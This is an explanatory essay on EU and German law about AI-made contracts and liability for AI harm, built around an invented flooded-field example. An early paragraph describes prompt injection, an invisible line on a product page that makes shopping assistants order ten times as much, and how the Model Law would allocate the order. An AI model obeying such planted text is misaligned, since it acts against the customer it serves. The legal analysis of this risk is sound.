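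German law already lets people avoid some contracts they concluded by mistake, even if the other side could not have noticed the mistake, but they may then have to compensate the other side for relying on the contract. It is less clear that this covers the milk, because the owner was not thinking about the order at all. A chapter of *AI-Contracting* separates the question of whether the order is the owner's from the question of whether the error matters. It compares German law with the Principles of European Contract Law, whose chapter on validity Lohsse annotated, and with a set of proposed new rules.

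The chapter also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that an AI system will read. A product page might contain an invisible line that makes shopping assistants order ten times as much. Under the Model Law, the order would still be the customer's. But if the seller planted the line, article 8 would stop the seller from relying on the order, because the seller knew that the customer did not expect the result. If an outsider planted it, the outcome would again depend on what the seller should have noticed.

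Wendehorst, who spoke at the colloquium on unexpected outcomes, has proposed more detailed principles of her own. According to the headings in *AI-Contracting*, the first step is to identify the operator, the second is to determine whether the system as such can be attributed to that person, and only then is it determined whether the particular output can. UNCITRAL has drawn significantly on her work, according to an announcement by her own university, the University of Vienna, *Christiane Wendehorst as a speaker at the 9th Münster Colloquium* (2025).

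The guide to the Model Law starts from the principle that those who use an automated system in their business bear the risk of what it does. This is close to the reasoning behind strict liability for cars. But the Model Law covers only contracts, so it determines whether the owner must pay for the milk, while other law governs liability.

Work on the subject has continued since the colloquium. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft for the European Law Institute, contains terms that companies could put into their contracts. UNCITRAL is collaborating on the project, and the institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. The terms are for dealings between businesses, so they would not help the owner of the refrigerator.

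## Who should pay for harm caused by AI

The editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, give their fullest statement on AI liability in their introduction to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), which came out of the April 2018 colloquium. They note that the introduction expresses only their personal opinion and does not bind the Commission.

The footnotes contain a few hints about which editor contributed what. The editors cite the volume containing Lohsse's chapter on German railway and car accidents when they discuss the history of liability, and a book Staudenmayer co-wrote when they discuss the political weight of EU summits. But Schulze is also a legal historian, so even the historical passage may not be Lohsse's. It is unclear whether Lohsse has published anything on AI liability as sole author, and the programme for the second colloquium on the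 subject, in November 2022, lists him only for the welcome. The 2019 argument is therefore best treated as the view of all three editors.

### The argument of 2019

The editors compare AI with electricity. Farmers first worked their water pumps by hand or with animals, and later connected them to the grid. A "smart" pump connects to AI in the cloud and to sensors in the field, and decides which plants to water, how much water to use and when to buy it cheaply. The editors think practically every product can change this way.

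They see two main difficulties for the law. A self-learning system can do things nobody could have predicted. When many devices and data services work together, it can be hard or impossible to find out which of them caused the damage. Businesses then don't know how much insurance they need, and users will not trust the technology if they doubt they would get compensation after an accident.

Legislators responded to earlier technologies, from railways to nuclear power stations, with strict liability. The editors doubt that extending it to AI would be enough, and at this point in the introduction they leave open whether AI needs completely new answers.

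Worldwide rules would suit a borderless technology best, but the editors thought them unrealistic because China and the US were competing for leadership in AI. Separate national rules would hinder trade in smart products within Europe, so the editors favoured EU rules. This would have been a big step for strict liability, which had developed mainly in national law.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 covered only movable things, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was one. A legislator could settle that, but the editors' more basic objection to relying on product liability is that many risks depend on how, and how much, people use an AI system, and can hardly be traced to a defect. The editors compare AI systems to cars, for which most people think the user or operator must be strictly liable in addition to the manufacturer. They see no reason to change this for self-driving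 cars.

An operator might reply that he could not have foreseen what a self-learning system would do. The editors call this argument "highly doubtful", because the operator creates the increased risk by keeping the system running and benefits from doing so. Creating a risk and profiting from it is a familiar justification for strict liability, but it also applies to the manufacturer. The operator, unlike the manufacturer, chooses where and how much to use the system, so the editors' argument is strongest where that choice makes a real difference to the danger.

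The editors compare two ways of writing a liability rule but do not draft one. A general clause would make operators liable for any AI system that poses a special risk. It would cover new technologies as they appear and help courts apply the law uniformly. But the necessary degree of risk is hard to define, and the editors want to avoid strict liability for every use of AI in a smartphone. Rules for particular sectors could build on existing law for road traffic or medical products, but they would always lag behind the technology because legislators need time to assess a risk and pass a law.

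Much would also depend on whether an operator who has installed every update and followed every safety standard escapes liability, and whether the victim must prove a defect or misconduct or only that the system caused the damage. A minimum amount for claims and a cap on compensation would make the risk easier to insure, and the editors consider insurance vital. Without it, they write, strict liability for mobile systems such as self-driving cars would probably not survive. They also want to avoid rules that discourage companies from making smart products or people from buying them.

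They conclude that completely new concepts are probably unnecessary. Fault, strict liability, product liability, liability for one's helpers, compulsory insurance and compensation funds can deal with AI if legislators adjust them carefully and combine them sector by sector, though none would be enough alone. This moderate conclusion leaves open most of the choices that decide who pays in a given case.

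### A flooded field

An invented case illustrates the differences. A farmer's smart pump has learned over two summers to water heavily before hot days. One night it runs for nine hours and floods a neighbour's field, causing €40,000 of damage to her fruit trees. The farmer has installed every update, and nobody finds a broken part.

| Basis of the claim | What the neighbour must prove | Who pays |
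|---|---|---|
| Fault | The farmer was careless and this caused the flood | The farmer pays €40,000 if careless, otherwise nothing |
| Product liability | The pump was defective and the defect caused the flood | The manufacturer pays €39,500 under the old German act, €40,000 under the new one |
| Strict operator liability | The pump caused the flood | The farmer or his insurer pays €40,000 |

On these facts the neighbour probably cannot recover damages for fault. Her claim against the manufacturer depends on whether a pump that learns incorrectly is defective. The €500 difference is the amount of any property damage that victims had to bear themselves under the old act. EU product liability also does not cover property used only for business, so the neighbour can rely on it if she grows fruit for her family, but a commercial fruit grower could not. That is a serious limitation for a technology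 that the editors introduce with an example from farming.

Strict operator liability gives the neighbour the easiest claim, because she would not have to investigate the software. The farmer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But if the law capped compensation at €30,000, the neighbour would bear the remaining €10,000.

Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar example, a smart watering system that floods the premises. The fault may lie in the system, in a humidity sensor from another company or in the weather data. Strict liability helps because it is at least clear whose pipes the water came from. But Wendehorst distinguishes physical risks from risks to fundamental rights. Recruitment software that favours men harms women without causing physical injury or property damage, and she thinks different kinds of risk may need different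 solutions.

German law might already make the farmer liable without any rule on AI. The *Haftpflichtgesetz*, the successor to the railway liability law of 1871, also covers damage from liquids that escape from pipelines, whether or not anyone was at fault. If a robot mower ruined the same trees, the statute would not cover the damage. Legislating sector by sector easily creates such gaps.

### Where the contributors differ

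In another chapter of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), Gerhard Wagner starts instead with the manufacturer, whom he describes as the "best cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. His reason is that control is shifting from users to manufacturers. The farmer cannot rewrite the pump's software, but the manufacturer can correct it in every pump it has sold. This is a good answer to the editors' point that the operator creates the risk, at least where the farmer only switched the pump on. It is less convincing if he installed the pump on a slope above his neighbour's trees. Wagner also recognises that control is divided when customers buy hardware and software from different companies.

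He also considers whether a robot could itself be liable. The European Parliament had raised this idea in 2017, in a plea for electronic personhood that Wendehorst calls "much-criticised". A robot has no money, so an injured person would gain nothing from suing it unless the law required someone to give it assets or insurance. It would be simpler to make that person liable.

Jean-Sébastien Borghetti asks how AI can be defective and discusses three comparisons: with a reasonable human, with another algorithm in the same situation, and with another algorithm's overall results. A careful farmer would not have watered for nine hours, so the pump fails the first test, but it may have made far fewer mistakes than a farmer over the year. The second test is hard on manufacturers, because for almost any accident, some other algorithm would probably have avoided it. The third is fairer, but the neighbour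 would need data on thousands of nights of watering by two competing products. Strict operator liability does not depend on whether the AI was defective, which supports the editors' view that product liability needs a supplement.

Gerald Spindler makes a case for strict liability for AI products, but ends with a combination of contract, strict liability and negligence. He does not rely on one basis partly because of problems with causation and with recourse between the companies involved. His combination is close to the editors' conclusion, though he builds much of it around the product and treats users and operators separately.

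Herbert Zech divides the dangers of AI into the risk that a system learns something harmful, the risk that comes from deep learning's reliance on probabilities, and the lack of transparency, which creates legal risks. Easier rules of proof can help with the third but not the first two, since a system can cause damage even when everyone can see what happened. Zech's distinction is therefore a better explanation of why some victims would need strict liability than the editors' general reference to a "black box".

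Ernst Karner disagrees with the editors more directly. He starts from self-driving cars and sees a need for a general rule on liability for special risks, whereas they prefer sector-by-sector rules. The example of the robot mower supports Karner. The smartphone supports the editors, but their objection may be less serious than it looks, because a general rule that covered only physical injury and property damage would exclude most uses of a phone.

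Strict liability does not help if nobody knows whether the pump caused the flood. Miquel Martín-Casals compares the usual all-or-nothing approach with proportional liability. If there is a 60% chance that the pump caused the damage and a 40% chance that a burst water main did, the farmer would pay €24,000 under proportional liability. A German court normally requires a high degree of certainty, so it would probably award the neighbour nothing.

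Georg Borges examines compulsory insurance for operators and for manufacturers, and funds that could pay for harm where insurance is missing. He sees disadvantages in funds that replace liability altogether, but thinks they may be useful during the transition to autonomous systems. One likely disadvantage is that a manufacturer has less reason to improve a faulty pump, for example, if a common fund pays for the flood damage it causes.

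### The Commission's two proposals

The Parliament returned to the subject in October 2020 with a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to have insurance. On 28 September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a new Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The seventh colloquium discussed both proposals seven weeks later. Its programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022), describes it as the first expert event on the proposals.

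The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of the claim but made such claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered the disclosure of information about a high-risk system, and could have presumed that the defendant's carelessness led to what the system did. If the neighbour had proved that the farmer ignored a warning to reset the pump, she might not have had to show how that failure affected the software's decision. But if the farmer had been careful, as in the original example, she would still have received no compensation.

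Neither proposal therefore contained the strict operator liability that the three editors had considered necessary in 2019. In the introduction to the book that followed, *Liability for AI* (2023), Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer ask whether there were other options and discuss holistic, targeted and coherent approaches.

Several contributors to *Liability for AI* (2023) look beyond the two proposals. Bernhard Koch describes a grey zone between fault and strict liability and asks where AI belongs in it. Wendehorst identifies what she calls the real "accountability gap" and suggests vicarious operator liability, under which a business would answer for a machine much as it answers for an employee. If a farm worker leaves a tap open, many legal systems make the farmer pay for the damage, and the farmer should not be better off for having given the job to software. The rule is narrower than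 strict liability because the victim must still show that the machine performed badly. It also fits the editors' preference for adapting old concepts.

Helmut Heiss found that the Commission had avoided the issue of compulsory insurance in the product liability proposal and postponed it in the AI liability proposal. Compulsory insurance would matter less under fault liability than under the strict liability the editors had in mind, but it would still matter, because a farmer who is liable for carelessness may also be unable to pay €40,000 in damages.

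The discussion panel included people the rules would affect. Karl Ortmann of the German Insurance Association commented mainly on the product liability proposal, including its disclosure duties, easier proof, manufacturer's defences and removal of the €500 threshold. Without the threshold, insurers may have to handle many small claims that were not worth making before. Ortmann also asked how the proposal would fit with Germany's special liability law for medicines, and whether hospitals could count as producers.

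Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the consumer organisation BEUC called the AI liability proposal "an obstacle course for consumers". He was concerned about its reliance on fault and its rules on disclosure and causation. The pump example supports his concern about fault, because a presumption about causation does not help a neighbour who cannot find anything the farmer did wrong. The insurers' concerns are also reasonable, but they are mostly about the cost of easier claims, and if the neighbour has no claim, the neighbour bears the cost of the harm instead.

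### What became law

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs both claims against careless operators of AI systems and strict operator liability.

The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), records that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, decided on its comments on 30 January 2026. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, first debated the bill on 4 March. It scheduled the final vote for 8 October, as Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung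 über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release of the following day, confirms that the Bundestag passed the act that week.

According to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the technology site ifun.de, the new rules apply in Germany from 9 December. They treat software as a product however the supplier delivers it, which settles the question the editors raised in 2019. Open-source software is exempt if people develop or provide it outside a business. Victims can also claim for damage to data they use privately. Because manufacturers can change a product after the sale, courts will consider updates and connected online services when deciding whether it was defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the importer, a fulfilment company or sometimes an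 online platform.

For the flooded field, the most important change is in the rules on proof. The neighbour can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect under the directive. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect is likely. Courts must also take into account that a product can go on learning after the sale, so the manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by blaming the flood on something the pump learned later. But liability still requires a defect, so the manufacturer pays nothing if the court finds that the pump was as safe as people could expect and the flood was a rare accident.

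Businesses expect more lawsuits. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a notice from the German chambers of industry and commerce, cites the new disclosure duties and the end of liability ceilings. BVMed (2026), the association of German medical technology companies, says that collective actions have become easier and that outside investors increasingly finance claims. These last two changes could matter more than the wording of the act, because few people would sue a software company on their own over a small loss.

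Nicolas expects the practical effect to remain unclear until courts decide when a software error gives rise to a claim. That may take years. The draft covered only products coming onto the market from 9 December 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). If the farmer bought his pump in November 2026 and it floods the field in 2030, the neighbour's claim against the manufacturer will still fall under the old act.
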